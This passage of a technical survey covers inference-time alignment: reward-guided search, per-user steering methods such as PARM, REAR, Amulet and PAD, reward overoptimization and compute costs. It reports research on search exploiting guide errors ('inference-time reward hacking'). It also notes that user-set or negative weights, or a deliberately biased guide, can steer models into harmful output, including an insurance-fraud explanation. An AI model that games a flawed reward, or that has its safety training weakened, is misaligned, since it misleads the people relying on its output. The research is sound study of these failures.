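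None of the other preference tree-search papers discussed here appears to compare Monte Carlo tree search with beam search at equal computation. *Reward-Guided Tree Search for Inference Time Alignment of Large Language Models*, by Hung, Majumder and colleagues, uses a reward model to guide a method called DARWIN. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* groups DARWIN with TreeBoN and ARGS as methods that prune weak candidates and apply the same search effort at every level. *Tree Reward-Aligned Search for TReASURe in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) compares methods at equal computation and reports better control of sentiment and toxicity than earlier methods. But it steers diffusion language models, which start from blanks and fill them in any order, so its branches differ in which blanks they fill first as well as in the words they choose.

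*Sample, Don't Search* (2025) questions whether the highest score is the right goal. It uses Markov chain Monte Carlo to produce a sequence of complete responses, each depending on the one before, whose distribution gradually approaches the reweighted distribution q. A longer tree search instead keeps raising the guide's score.

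## Steering toward the preferences of a particular user

The methods described so far use the same reward for every user. Suppose 60% of people prefer a short answer to some question and 40% prefer a long one. A Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to all their votes scores the short answer log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 higher. A search that maximises this score always returns the short answer, so 40% of users get the answer they like less. To serve both groups, the score has to depend on the user.

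### One guide per attribute

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, let the user set a weight for each of several attributes. They tune one copy of a model for each attribute and combine the copies' predictions. With tuned copies t₁ to t_k and weights w₁ to w_k that sum to one, multi-objective decoding chooses the token with the highest value of

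t₁(token)^w₁ · t₂(token)^w₂ · … · t_k(token)^w_k

The formula follows from the ideal distribution for RLHF. If every copy started from p₀ and was tuned perfectly with the same β, each copy's distribution is proportional to p₀ · exp(rᵢ/β). The weighted product is then proportional to p₀ · exp((w₁r₁ + … + w_k r_k)/β), which is the ideal RLHF distribution for the user's weighted average of the rewards. As with proxy-tuning, this result is exact for complete responses and approximate token by token.

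Suppose a response has just answered the question in one sentence. A copy tuned for brevity stops there with probability 0.8, and a copy tuned for detail stops with probability 0.1. Otherwise, each continues with "It".

| Weight on brevity | Weight on detail | Combined probability of stopping |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.21 |
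| 0 | 1 | 0.10 |

Because the method always takes the most probable token, it stops here if the weight on brevity is above 0.61 and continues if the weight is below that. Equal weights therefore don't necessarily produce a response of medium length.

With copies of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 tuned for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, equal weights earned 12.8% more total reward than averaging the copies' parameters, although percentages of a reward score mean little. Retraining the model for each set of weights balanced harmlessness and humour better but took much more computation.

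Combining models can also weaken an ability. Shi and colleagues mixed a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter chat models. With a weight of 0.75 on the coding model, the mixture scored 45.1% on a coding benchmark, above the coding model's own 41.7%. With equal weights, it scored 22.0%, lower than any of the three models alone.

### One guide that takes the weights as input

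Multi-objective decoding needs several tuned copies of the large model. A weak-to-strong version tunes small models instead, and GenARM can similarly use one small reward model per attribute, but all of these small models still have to run for every token. *PARM* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with a single model that adjusts to how much weight the user gives each attribute.

PARM adjusts to each user with an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a frozen model. LoRA, the usual kind, adds the product of two thin matrices, B · A, to a large weight matrix. PARM puts a small square matrix W between them and computes part of W from the user's preference weights. In the experiments, this part is a 4 × 4 block, so switching users changes only 16 numbers for each adapted matrix.

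In each training step, the program draws random attribute weights, computes GenARM's loss on each attribute's preference data, and takes the weighted sum of the losses. At inference time, it multiplies the strong model's next-token probabilities by the guide's, as GenARM does.

The table compares PARM with guides trained separately. Both the 1.1-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter guides steered for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the 1.1-billion-parameter guides also steered for humour. Hypervolume measures the range of score combinations that a method can match or beat. Weighted reward is the average score after multiplying each attribute's score by the user's weight for it.

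| Guide and strong model | Method | Hypervolume | Weighted reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.1B guiding 7B | Multi-objective decoding, small models | 42.9 | 0.92 |
| 1.1B guiding 7B | GenARM | 44.4 | 0.93 |
| 1.1B guiding 7B | PARM | 82.1 | 1.42 |
| 7B guiding 65B | Multi-objective decoding, small models | 96.6 | 2.94 |
| 7B guiding 65B | GenARM | 114.8 | 1.81 |
| 7B guiding 65B | PARM | 121.7 | 3.46 |

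PARM did best on both measures, but a high weighted reward doesn't prove that it follows the weights. A method that ignored the weights and scored 3 on every attribute would get a weighted reward of 3. PARM also sped up inference by less than the factor of k that the paper claims for k attributes. With three attributes, PARM took 39 seconds to write 512 tokens and GenARM took 48, because both methods have to run the strong model.

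Letting users set the weights becomes a safety problem when harmlessness is one of the attributes. With all the weight on helpfulness, a model guided by PARM explained how to commit insurance fraud. Shi and colleagues showed that weights can also be negative, and giving a negative weight to a copy of the model tuned for safety steered the output toward harmful answers. A provider would therefore have to set some weights itself instead of leaving them to users.

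### Learning the weights from a user's choices

Few people could assign a numerical weight to an attribute such as humour. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) estimates the weights by showing a user pairs of responses, chosen to reduce uncertainty about the weights, and asking which is better. *Drift* (2025) also fits attribute weights to a few examples and applies them during decoding.

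Both approaches assume that a short list of attributes describes what a person wants. A longer list describes people better but is harder to satisfy. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) tested up to ten objectives, and the reward for the worst-served objective fell as the number grew. The weights may also vary, since *EXACT* (2026) reports that one user's preferences can differ between topics. For example, someone may want a brief weather forecast but a detailed medical explanation.

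### Comparing a model with and without a description of the user

A description in words can express preferences that no list of attributes includes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *REAR*, turn such a description into a score by running the same model with and without it. Write p(y | q) for the probability of a response given only the question, and p(y | q, d) for its probability given the question and the description. The score is

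log p(y | q) + λ · (log p(y | q, d) − log p(y | q))

The first term is the question part of the reward. The bracketed term is the preference part, which measures how much the description raises the response's probability. The preference part has the same form as an implicit reward, with the prompted model in place of the tuned model. With λ = 1, the score is the response's log-probability under the ordinary prompted model.

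The paper's example is a user who asks for enjoyable ways to study maths but dislikes games. With made-up log-probabilities, the score works like this:

| Suggestion | Without description | With description | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A quiz game | −40 | −44 | −44 | −120 |
| A study group | −46 | −45 | −45 | −26 |

The description makes the game less likely, but the prompted model still slightly prefers it. Any λ above 1.2 reverses the order.

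Zhang, Wang and colleagues state as a proposition that the reward a model has learned splits into a question part and a preference part. However, their proof defines the preference part as whatever remains after subtracting the question part, so only experiments can show whether this remainder measures satisfaction.

In the best-of-N version, the model prompted with the description writes 16 responses. One extra pass over each response, without the description, computes the other probabilities needed for the score. The tree search resembles beam search that extends the text one line at a time, but it keeps a varied set of high-scoring continuations. Like an implicit reward, the score also applies to unfinished text.

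The tests used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and three benchmarks. PrefEval tests whether a model respects preferences that a user revealed earlier in a conversation, Multifaceted Bench grades responses against criteria written for each request, and Ping-Pong grades role-play. The plain prompting baseline is the prompted model's greedy output.

| Test | Plain prompting | Best-of-16, model judges itself | Best-of-16, REAR | Tree search, REAR |
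| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PrefEval, stated preference | 67.0 | 69.0 | 74.1 | 77.7 |
| PrefEval, multiple choice | 71.5 | 74.7 | 78.2 | 78.6 |
| PrefEval, implied preference | 12.0 | 12.9 | 16.2 | 19.1 |
| Multifaceted Bench | 75.3 | 76.1 | 76.3 | 76.8 |
| Ping-Pong | 2.97 | 3.01 | 3.07 | 3.03 |

REAR clearly helps when a user has stated a preference. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, tree search with λ = 20 raised the score for stated preferences from 74.6 to 86.4. REAR makes little difference on Multifaceted Bench. The paper recommends λ = 20, but its reported score of 77.7 comes from λ = 3, and λ = 20 gives 76.3. For tree search on Ping-Pong, the best λ was 1, which gives the preference no extra weight. Raising λ made responses fit the preference better but made them less helpful.

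The gains look largest, relative to the baseline, when other conversation comes between the preference and the question. After five extra turns, plain prompting scored 13.3 and tree search scored 33.4. But repeating the preference next to the question should help more, since plain prompting scored 67.0 without the extra turns. A program running REAR could easily do this, because it already has to know which text states the preference in order to leave that text out.

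REAR needs no reward model or small guide, because the strong model scores its own text. A small model could in principle calculate the preference part for a larger one, but the experiments don't test this. Best-of-16 took 14 times as long as greedy decoding, and tree search took 48 times as long.

### Applying the description at every token

*Amulet* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) uses the same two versions of a model to change each next-token distribution directly. It starts from the prompted distribution and repeatedly pushes it away from the unprompted one, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

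The repeated updates turn out to be unnecessary. Each one multiplies the prompted distribution by some power of the ratio between prompted and unprompted probabilities, and that power depends only on the settings. With 60 rounds and the paper's settings, the result is

prompted · (prompted/unprompted)^4.6

rescaled to sum to one. This is the proxy-tuning formula with a fairly strong setting, and a program could compute it in one step.

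Zhang, Bai and colleagues tested Amulet by asking four models to be creative, verbose, concise or uplifting on four sets of questions. Amulet had the highest reward-model score in 75% of the 64 combinations of model, preference and question set. For creative answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average score was 0.33 with no instruction, 0.34 with plain prompting and 0.56 with Amulet. Qwen2-7B-Instruct benefited much less, and its answers scored lower with Amulet than with plain prompting when the user wanted verbose answers.

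When Zhang, Wang and colleagues retested Amulet on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it scored 68.5 on stated preferences in PrefEval, compared with 67.0 for plain prompting, but did worse than plain prompting on multiple choice and role-play. It also took 92 times as long as greedy decoding, although the original paper describes the overhead of its updates as negligible. Zhang, Wang and colleagues developed a competing method, so their retest isn't neutral, but they used the original code and settings. Amulet therefore seems good at exaggerating a style in some models, but there is little evidence that it helps with more specific preferences.

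### A trained guide that reads the description

*PAD* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trains a separate guide, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, to convert a description of the user's preferences into a set of weights. The guide applies these weights to the log-ratios between its tuned and untuned predictions to produce a personalized implicit reward. PAD then chooses among the ten most likely tokens as ARGS does, but uses this reward in place of a reward model's score.

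PAD's headline win rates over the unsteered model, as judged by GPT-4, are 84% and 80% on two sets of prompts. Plain prompting reached 78% and 75%. Those figures come from steering for one attribute at a time. When the user wanted all three at once, the results were:

| Attribute | P-Soups, prompting | P-Soups, PAD | HelpSteer2, prompting | HelpSteer2, PAD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helpful | 70% | 63% | 51% | 43% |
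| Harmless | 87% | 87% | 82% | 77% |
| Humorous | 71% | 83% | 47% | 88% |
| Average | 76% | 78% | 60% | 69% |

PAD's whole advantage comes from humour, and PAD made responses less helpful than prompting did. Chen and colleagues report that it beat prompting on attributes absent from its training, such as "expert" and "creative", in all eight combinations they tried. Generating text with PAD took two to three times as long as greedy decoding. These tests did not involve weak-to-strong steering, because the guide was at least as large as every model it steered.

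### Whose preferences the experiments measured

| Method | What it knows about the user | Choices or examples needed | "Users" in the tests | Judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multi-objective decoding | Weights | None | Points on a grid of weights | Reward models and ability benchmarks |
| PARM | Weights | None | Points on a grid of weights | Reward models |
| PAD | A description | None | Simulated profiles | Reward models and GPT-4 |
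| Amulet | An instruction | None | Single-word styles | A reward model and GPT-4o |
| REAR | A description | None | Profiles in benchmarks | GPT-4.1, or an answer key for multiple choice |

None of these five methods was judged by its intended users. A model that grades humour can detect whether a response contains jokes, but not whether a particular person finds them funny. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* recruited people through a web application and compared its responses with GPT-4o's. Because it couldn't fine-tune GPT-4o, it had the model write many variants with random attributes and selected the one that best fitted the user's estimated weights, which is best-of-N with a personal reward. The paper acknowledges that for some users it may find no attributes that improve on the ordinary response.

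### Small adapters and plain prompts as alternatives

Shi and colleagues argue for steering because a developer can tune a model for each of a few objectives but can't retrain one for every user. This is a good argument against fully retraining a large model, but personalization rarely requires that. In *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning* (2024), each user has a small adapter trained on their own history, and everyone shares the frozen base model. For a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, a rank-8 LoRA adapter on three attention matrices per layer has about 6.3 million parameters and takes up 13 megabytes, so storing one per user costs little.

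Training an adapter takes personal data and some computation. *From Retrieval to Weights* (2026) notes that training on a narrow set of texts, without general data mixed in, often weakens a model's ability to follow instructions. *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (2025) avoids training for each user by using a second network to generate the adapter's weights from a written profile in a single pass. This method needs no more from the user than REAR or PAD does, and the model then generates text without a search.

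*LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (2026) compares these options on the same users. The table shows results for Gemma-3-1B with rank-32 adapters on one of the paper's two measures. Higher scores are better.

| Method | Average score | Users who did better than with the shared adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model alone | 23.1 | – |
| Model with the user's examples in the prompt | 23.3 | – |
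| One adapter shared by everyone | 33.4 | – |
| Shared adapter with the user's examples in the prompt | 33.8 | 61% |
| Adapter fine-tuned for each user | 33.5 | 56% |
| Adapter generated for each user | 34.8 | 87% |

Adapting the model to the task for all users produced nearly all of the improvement, and personalizing it added at most 1.4 points. On the other measure, adding the user's examples to the prompt worked best, and generated adapters did slightly worse than the adapter shared by all users. Personalization may therefore account for little of a method's gain over an unadapted model, which is a reason to doubt personalization results that lack a baseline adapted for all users.

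Steering's lack of a separate model for each user is therefore a weak reason to choose it. For a user with no history, the main alternative is a sentence in the prompt, which adds almost no computation. PAD and REAR scored 0 to 12 points higher than that, depending on the task, but took 2 to 48 times as long as greedy decoding. If the user has a long history, the alternative is an adapter, but none of the papers on the five methods in the table of users compares steering with an adapter trained on one person's data. Which of the two needs less computation depends on how many responses that person will request.

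The case for steering is stronger when the strong model changes often, because an adapter fits only the model it was made for. Chen and colleagues used one guide with four other models from the Gemma, Mistral and Llama families without retraining it, and GPT-4 preferred the steered responses 75% to 85% of the time. The two approaches can also be combined. *CARD* (2026) adapts a model to clusters of similar users and adds reward-guided decoding for personalization.

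## When the search exploits errors in the guide

All of these searches favour the responses that the guide scores highest. A response can score highest because it is good or because the guide overrates it, and comparing more candidates makes it more likely that one of them is badly overrated. Past some point, the true quality of the chosen response stops rising or starts to fall, which is called overoptimization. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value.

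### Two kinds of error

Suppose the quality of a model's responses follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the guide's score is the quality plus an independent random error with the same spread. Gao and colleagues give a formula for this situation. The expected quality of a response with a given score is

average quality + (score − average score) · Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

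Here the fraction is one half, so only half of the winner's lead in score reflects better quality, and the rest is luck. The winner of best-of-16 scores 2.50 above average, but its quality is only 1.25 above average. With a perfect guide, the winner's quality would be 1.77 above average. This kind of error makes the search less efficient, but true quality still rises as the number of candidates grows.

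A second guide scores 999 of every 1,000 responses exactly right but gives the remaining one a 5, although its true quality is −2.

| Candidates | Random error: score | Random error: true quality | Blind spot: score | Blind spot: true quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.82 | 1.71 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.75 | 2.08 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 4.35 | −0.07 |
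| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 5.00 | −2.00 |

With 100 candidates, the second guide is better. With 1,000, at least one flawed response turns up 63% of the time and the whole gain disappears. Both guides' scores rise with each row of the table, so someone watching only the score would not notice the problem.

### How true quality rises and falls

Gao and colleagues made the first systematic measurements in 2022, using small reward models as guides and a large gold model as the measure of true reward. True reward rose and then fell, which random error of the first kind can't explain. They attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike anything in the guide's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the guide may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

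For best-of-N, they found that the gain in true reward follows

d · (α − β·d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. The constant α measures how fast quality rises at first, and β how fast errors catch up. The peak is at d = α/(2β). With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, it comes at 4 nats, or about 150 candidates, and the gain is gone at 16 nats, or about 24 million. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from results with up to 1,000 candidates, and it then predicted results with up to 60,000. Larger guides had a smaller β. Guides of every size were barely better than guessing when they had fewer than about 2,000 comparisons to learn from.

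Best-of-N approaches the decline slowly because its divergence from the base model grows only logarithmically with N. Chunk-level search can move the output much further with the same number of candidates per round, so it may reach the decline sooner, even with few candidates.

True reward also peaked and then fell during training in Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs, and a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO when GPT-4's win rates replace true reward. In many of the tuned and untuned pairs that serve as guides, the tuned model was trained with DPO, so a guide may be overoptimized before the search begins. The paper also reports that smaller models extrapolate more strongly from simple features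 such as length, which is a particular concern for weak guides.

### How much search the training data can support

Aouad and colleagues derive a limit on the gain from the amount of preference data. In their model, the rewards of possible responses follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a divergence of K nats, the gain can't exceed

σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

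where p is the probability that any given response is relevant to the prompt. The second term has a simple explanation. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are possible answers to this prompt. The data contain no information about the others, so the most a guide can do is find the best of those 2pM. For best-of-N, this means that the useful number of candidates grows at most roughly in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons.

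In the experiment, the guides chose among up to 8,192 responses from a 4-billion-parameter model. The experiment identified the number of candidates that gave the highest true reward for each guide. That peak rose roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. √(log M) increases by only 40% between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest guide, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation and log M explained 99.0%, so the exact formula is uncertain, but returns diminish steeply under both. The experiment added comparisons by increasing the number of prompts from 2 to 1,000, so it measures the value of more varied data as much as that of more data.

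### Coverage and pessimism

The strong model matters too. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, show that the best achievable result depends on coverage, which describes how readily the model writes the responses we want. They measure it by averaging the ratio

(target probability of a response) / (model's probability of that response)

over responses drawn from the target distribution. Suppose 5% of a model's responses are good and the target is to produce only those, in the same proportions. Every ratio is then 20, so the coverage number C is 20. A higher number means worse coverage.

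Let ε² be the guide's mean squared error on the model's ordinary responses. Huang and colleagues prove that for any selection method, there is some case where it falls short of the target by at least ¼ · √(C · ε²). When ε is 0.1, this lower bound is 0.11 for C = 20 and 0.79 for C = 1,000. The shortfall comes from rare responses, because errors on them barely affect the average. A guide that misjudges one response in 1,000 by a full point, and is otherwise perfect, has an ε of only 0.03.

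Best-of-N can reach this limit with the right N, but only if the target never makes any response vastly more probable than the model does. Past a critical N, its guarantee fails and it can get worse. The alternative that Huang and colleagues propose, InferenceTimePessimism, doesn't always return the top scorer. It accepts or rejects sampled responses at random so that the output approximates a more cautious target. RLHF's KL penalty leads to weights of exp(r/β). InferenceTimePessimism uses a chi-squared penalty, which punishes large probability ratios more heavily and leads to weights of

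max(0, (r − λ)/β)

with λ set so that the probabilities sum to one. With β = 1 and λ = 0, a score of 5 gets 2.5 times the weight of a score of 2, compared with 20 times under the exponential. A rare overrated response therefore gains much less. This target doesn't depend on the number of samples, so drawing more only brings the output closer to it.

Huang and colleagues tested best-of-N and InferenceTimePessimism on GSM8K's word problems, with several language models and a reward model called OASST. As N grew, best-of-N's accuracy rose and then fell, while InferenceTimePessimism kept its gains. InferenceTimePessimism still requires choosing β, and the best value depends on how wrong the guide is, which a user generally doesn't know.

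### Finding the best amount of search

Khalaf and colleagues try to measure where the decline begins. They rank a model's ordinary responses from 0 to 1 by the guide's score. How often best-of-n picks each rank depends only on n, so they can use the average true quality at each rank to calculate the average true quality of best-of-n's picks for every n.

They prove that for best-of-N and similar methods this curve has at most one turning point. True quality can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They call this theorem the "inevitability of reward hacking", but it doesn't show that quality must eventually fall. If the guide is good enough, quality can keep rising.

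A single turning point is easy to find. The proposed algorithm, HedgeTune, takes a sample of responses with both guide scores and true scores, and solves for the setting at which the curve is flat. Suppose a guide's ranking matches true quality, except that everything in the top 1% is worthless. The expected quality is then

n/(n + 1) · 0.99^(n+1)

This rises from 0.49 for a single response to 0.81 for nine or ten, then falls to 0.36 for 100. The true scores must come from another source, such as a stronger judge that takes too much compute to run on every candidate.

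HedgeTune can also set the strength of soft best-of-n, the randomised version of the method. In a test with 60,000 responses to one prompt, Khalaf and colleagues reversed the relation between score and quality for the highest-scoring 5%. Well-tuned soft best-of-n achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n when there were about 50 or more candidates.

They also propose Best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of candidates, one plus a draw from a Poisson distribution, and returns the best. If the guide's scores are uniformly distributed, the method's KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the smallest possible for the same average score. It therefore approximates RLHF's ideal distribution with little computation, but it doesn't correct the guide's errors and needs the same tuning.

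### Rewards that a guide can learn

In theoretical work from August 2026, Hanneke and colleagues ask the more basic question of which rewards a guide can learn from preference data at all. They consider rewards under which each response is either good or bad. The training data are prompts, each with several of the model's responses labelled good or bad. Beyond these data, the learner knows only that the true reward belongs to some class of possible rewards.

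Hanneke and colleagues prove that a class of rewards is learnable for inference-time alignment exactly when its "alignment dimension" is finite. Given d pairs of responses, each pair answering one prompt, there are 2^d ways to label one response in each pair good and the other bad. The alignment dimension is the largest d for which the class can fit every such labelling of some set of d pairs. A class of 1,000 rewards has a dimension of at most 9, because ten pairs have 1,024 labellings. If any response could be good regardless of all the others, the dimension is infinite and the labels don't help with new prompts. When the dimension is finite, their procedure learns to compare two responses and then runs a tournament among the candidates.

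The result has limited practical use so far. A neural network stored at finite precision can represent only finitely many rewards, so its dimension is finite, but the amount of data it needs could be enormous. The definition of learnability also allows the required training data to depend on the number of candidates, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a guide trained on a fixed dataset will stay reliable as a search grows.

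### Preferences that no single score can represent

No single score can fit every pattern of preferences, even with unlimited data. Suppose three equal groups of users rank responses A, B and C from best to worst. The first group's order is A, B, C, the second's is B, C, A, and the third's is C, A, B. Two thirds of users then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Most users therefore prefer one of the other responses to whichever one the score ranks highest.

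*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) replaces the score with a model that estimates how many people would prefer one response to another. Its method, Best-of-Nash, applies this model to every pair of N candidates. It then picks a candidate at random, with probabilities set so that no candidate would beat the random pick more than half the time. In the example, each response gets a probability of one third. If one response beats all the others, the method always returns it. A faster variant, Nash Mirror Descent, approximates the same probabilities by repeatedly reweighting the candidates. Both methods need 2,016 comparisons for 64 candidates.

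The guarantee is weak for ordinary text. The error bound is proportional to a coverage number equal to one divided by the probability of the model's least likely response. For a response of several hundred tokens, that number is so large that the bound does not rule out any result.

The experiments used 64 candidates from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with a preference model of the same size. A language model compared the results with reference answers for 100 prompts per dataset. Best-of-Nash raised the win rate, with ties counted as half a win, from 62.9% to 73.5% on Reddit summaries, from 44.1% to 68.8% on HelpSteer2 and from 23.9% to 48.8% on UltraFeedback. These gains are relative to the unsteered model, so they don't separate the effect of handling cyclical preferences from the effect of choosing among 64 responses.

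### Why a weak guide can still help

A guide doesn't have to write well to be useful. If quality and score both follow bell curves, the expected gain from best-of-N is

(correlation between score and quality) × (spread of quality) × (expected maximum of N standard normal draws)

The guide affects the gain only through how well its scores correlate with quality among the strong model's candidates for one prompt. With 16 candidates, even a correlation of 0.3 raises quality by about half a standard deviation. Judging can also be much easier than writing, as with the small model that could recognise valid Hamiltonian cycles but not generate one.

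In best-of-N, weak-to-strong search and W2S-AlignTree, the strong model generates all the text. The guide can pick a bad candidate but can't add its own clumsy sentences or factual mistakes. Methods in which the guide writes words or changes token probabilities lack this protection.

The benefit should shrink as the strong model improves. If its candidates are all fairly good, their quality varies less, but the guide's errors may be just as large. Halving the spread of quality in the first example, with the same random error, reduces the gain from best-of-16 from 1.25 to 0.39. Gao and colleagues found a similar pattern with a 12-million-parameter guide, which improved a 6-billion-parameter model less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one. For both models, true reward peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between the guide's score and the true reward was nearly the same. The larger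 model therefore gained less but didn't overoptimize more. This result is reassuring for weak-to-strong steering, although it rests on only two model sizes.

### When a weak guide should fail

Weak guidance becomes harmful when it gives the strong model's better answers lower scores. Suppose a strong model answers a question correctly 80% of the time and otherwise repeats a popular misconception, which the guide scores higher because the misconception was common in the guide's training data. Best-of-N then returns the correct answer only if every candidate is correct. The success rate falls with each added candidate, from 80% with one to 41% with four and 3% with sixteen. The strong model's knowledge doesn't prevent this because the guide's scores determine the final choice.

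This is most likely where the guide lacks knowledge that the strong model has, such as a recent fact or a subtle objection. Some of the harmful pairings in earlier sections fit this explanation, including those with small guides that lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on TruthfulQA. People or a trusted judge can compare the strong model's responses to the same prompts to see how often the guide's scores match their judgments, especially on the responses it scores highest. This is a better check than the guide's own benchmark score, which won't reveal the problem.

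Someone can also deliberately build a guide that promotes the wrong preferences. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier work showing that decoding-time steering can weaken a model's safety training.

### Measurements with weak guides

Khalaf and colleagues used guides with 44 million parameters to steer a model with 1.4 billion, and measured how response quality changed with search effort. They trained the guides on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labelled by a gold reward model, and in some runs they corrupted 25% of the labels. The guides then chose among up to 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. True reward sometimes rose and then fell as the number of candidates, n, grew. Choosing n well, or choosing a good setting for soft best-of-n, avoided the fall. When a guide's scores conflicted with the true reward throughout, it was best not to steer at all.

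Hosseini and colleagues report a more favourable result. On Reddit summaries, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters did about as well as one with 8 billion at choosing among an 8-billion-parameter model's responses. Summaries may be an easy case, and the result covers only choosing among complete responses.

None of the experiments described here measures how true quality changes over a wide range of search effort when a weak pair guides a beam or tree search. Zhou and colleagues' tests of search width mostly compare ways of dividing a small number of candidates. Their tests of chunk length come closest, because shorter chunks let the guide intervene more often. Overoptimization could explain why the shortest chunks weren't the best for summaries, but so could the difficulty of judging a summary from its first few words.

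## What search costs compared with fine-tuning

Fine-tuning takes a lot of resources once, while search takes some for every response. Which is more efficient depends on how many responses people request and on whether computation, waiting time or memory matters most. Waiting time can stay almost constant while computation, measured in arithmetic operations, grows sixteenfold. Memory determines which models a machine can run. Both approaches also need data and engineering before the first response.

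A fine-tuned model takes no more compute to run than the original. *InSPO* (2025), for example, reports that its variant of DPO lengthens training by 18% to 25% but adds nothing to inference time.

### Counting operations

Qiu and colleagues measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single additions or multiplications. For each token that a model reads or writes, they count

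2 · (parameters + 2 · layers · width · context length)

The factor of 2 is there because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. The second term covers attention, the comparison of each token with earlier ones. Llama-3-8B has 8 billion parameters, 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and a context length of 8,192, which gives about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOPs per token. The total for best-of-N is then

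2 · (prompt tokens + N · maximum length) · FLOPs per token

The factor of 2 accounts for a scoring model of the same size, which processes every token the first model generates. With 128 candidates of 384 tokens each, the total is 49,152 tokens, so best-of-128 takes 2 · 49,152 · 2 × 10¹⁰ = 1.97 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs, the figure the paper gives. A single unsteered response takes 7.7 × 10¹² FLOPs, 1/256 as much.

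The formula overstates the compute used for attention because it counts 8,192 comparisons for every token, when no response is longer than 384 tokens. Correcting this lowers the total by about a fifth.

Qiu and colleagues use the same total for TreeBoN, since every layer of the tree generates as many tokens as best-of-N would. However, they leave out the computation needed for the tuned model to score the first three layers and for a separate reward model to process all 128 finished responses. Including both steps, TreeBoN uses 38% more computation than best-of-128, or about 9% more if the reward model processes each shared opening only once. The smallest tree would still use at most 9% of best-of-128's computation, up from 6.3%, so the case for it hardly changes.

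### Why waiting time differs from computation

A model can read a finished text in one pass but has to write one token at a time. For each new token, the GPU reads all the model's weights from memory. Llama-3-8B takes up 16 GB at 16 bits per weight, so a GPU that reads 2 terabytes per second needs 8 milliseconds per token. The arithmetic for that token takes less than a tenth of a millisecond. An otherwise idle GPU can therefore write 16 candidates in parallel in almost the same time as one. In a busy service, other users' requests already fill the spare capacity, so 16 candidates take the place of 16 other responses.

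Parallel hardware can extend all 16 candidates at once when W = 4 and K = 4, but each candidate's tokens must still be generated in order. With L = 5, chunk-level beam search writes a 50-token film review in ten rounds of five steps. The search generates 800 tokens in total, but the strong model takes 50 successive steps, the same number as in ordinary generation. The main additional delay comes from scoring the candidates after each round.

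Monte Carlo tree search takes longer because each round uses the scores from the previous one. Ding and colleagues say that each round of W2S-AlignTree takes one run of the strong model and K runs of the weak one, so m rounds take m · (1 + K) runs. Both per-round counts are too low. Writing K chunks of L tokens takes L successive runs of the strong model, each covering K sequences. If each chunk is a single token, one run supplies all K tokens, but the strong model still has to process K texts because the selection formula uses the entropy at each new node. Scoring K chunks takes 2K runs because the guide is a pair of models.

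Suppose m is 100, K is 4 and L is 5. The search then needs 500 successive runs of the strong model, which together generate 2,000 tokens, and 800 runs of the small models. The paper's formula gives only 100 runs of the strong model and 400 of the weak one. Generating a 50-token response the ordinary way takes 50 runs of the strong model, so the search would take at least ten times as long. The real figure could be higher or lower, because the paper gives neither m nor any timings. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that the search is slower than ordinary decoding and call this a deliberate trade-off for better alignment.

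### Measured times

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 report how long their methods took to run. The table gives each result as a multiple of the time plain generation took in the same test.

| Method | Full responses written | Time relative to plain generation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak-to-strong decoding (2025) | 1 | 0.84–1.03 per token |
| Reward-shifted speculative sampling (2025) | 1 | 1.4–1.6 |
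| ALIGNBEAM without its judge (2026) | 1 | 2 |
| ALIGNBEAM with its judge (2026) | 3 | 5 |
| CARDS with Llama-3-8B (2025 test) | 1, from many sampled segments | 7.0 |
| Best-of-10 with Llama-3-8B (2025 test) | 10 | 8.9 |
| Best-of-16 with REAR's score (2026) | 16 | 14 |
| Tree search with REAR's score (2026) | Several, from a shared tree | 48 |

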